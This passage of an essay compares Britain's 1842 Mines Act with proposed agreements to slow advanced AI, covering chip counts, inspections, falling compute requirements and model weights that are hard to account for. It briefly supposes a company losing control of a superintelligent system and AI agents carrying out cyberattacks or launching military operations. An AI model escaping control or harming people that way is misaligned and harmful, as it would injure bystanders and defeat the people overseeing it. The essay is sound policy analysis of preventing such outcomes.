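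Breaches of an AI rule might be easier to detect than breaches of the Act of 1842, at least for now. A boy of nine looked much like a boy of ten, and he could have been in any of thousands of pits. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (2026) by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize). Most such chips sit in relatively few large data centres, and only a few factories make them. Research is much easier to hide than training, because a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads.

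The quality of inspection matters as much here as it did in the mines. Tremenheere stayed above ground, whereas Amodei's embedded evaluators would be like inspectors who went down with the miners every morning. No Chinese company has agreed to admit such evaluators, and Peter Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept intrusive inspections today. But he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

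Mine owners had substitutes for young children, such as boys of twelve, ponies and rails. A company that delays its next model has a partial substitute too, because it can keep selling its current one. Most proposed rules for advanced AI would leave existing systems running. But those systems may do much less for patients than new ones would. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slowdown would presumably cause some deaths like his. A state that fears attack has no obvious substitute for matching its rival's weapons unless an ally protects it, so the lesson about substitutes applies badly to armies, though it applies fairly well to companies.

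No mine owner could take over the whole coal trade by employing eight-year-olds, so a large enough fine could cancel the gain even if it came a year later. A state or company that got far enough ahead in AI might be beyond punishment by the time anyone noticed. If so, later penalties would be useless, and a rule would have to prevent the breach. The lesson from coal applies to AI only if the first developer's gain is modest or temporary, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

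In one way an AI agreement should be easier to reach. Children bore most of the harm of mine work, and the owners bore none. If a company lost control of a superintelligent system, the harm would reach its owners and its government as well, so even a selfish developer has a reason to be careful. This is why *C* has so much influence in the model. But a catastrophe from AI is a forecast that many people reject, whereas the Commission of 1842 could interview children who were already suffering. Other harms from AI are much more like those of the mines. When a company replaces its clerks with AI, the clerks bear the harm, and the victims of a cyberattack may have no connection to the developer whose agents carried it out.

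The Act of 1842 restricted one way of mining coal. The Shenzhen understanding would similarly stop AI from launching a major military operation by itself, while letting both armies keep the technology. Rules against other particular uses, such as designing biological weapons, could draw on the same experience. A slowdown differs from the Act mainly in that it would restrict the technology itself, so the coal case is poor evidence about whether rivals could agree to one. Arms control and the countries that chose not to build nuclear weapons are a better guide.

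Musk's suggestion lies between the two, since companies would keep developing new capabilities but delay their release. This would address misuse by customers but do much less about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### How long the option will last

Parliament's delay was terrible for the children who worked in the mines in the meantime, but it never made a ban impossible. A minimum age of fourteen was easier to impose in 1911 than it would have been in 1842. With AI, waiting may make restraint harder. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

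Peter Barnett describes how governments could lose the option of agreeing to slow down. The kind of agreement he has in mind would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and let other countries verify compliance. It would work only while dangerous models required a large number of chips and governments knew where those chips were.

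Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 100 chips would be enough in just over six years at the slow rate, or about twenty months at the fast rate. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but 100 would fit in an ordinary office. An agreement that lasted more than a few months would therefore probably have to restrict some research as well as chips. Limits on research would be harder to enforce and would stop some useful work.

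An AI model is harder to control once it has been trained. Training needs a huge cluster of chips, but afterwards a few may be enough to run a copy. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors and still be unable to prove that no other copy existed. Nuclear bombs are much easier to account for because each one has to be built separately.

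Some of the other changes could be reversed. A government that refuses inspections this year might accept them after a serious accident, just as attitudes to AI shifted after the Hugging Face incident. But if the accident involves a model that has already spread, an agreement may no longer work.

Peter Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. This reasoning needs some caution, because people can use an unknown deadline to justify almost any measure at any time. But his immediate proposals are fairly modest. Governments would track advanced chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and exchange information with rivals. None of these would stop anyone from training a model next year. They would cost money and reduce privacy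 somewhat, and export controls on chipmaking equipment would probably annoy China, whose cooperation the plan needs.
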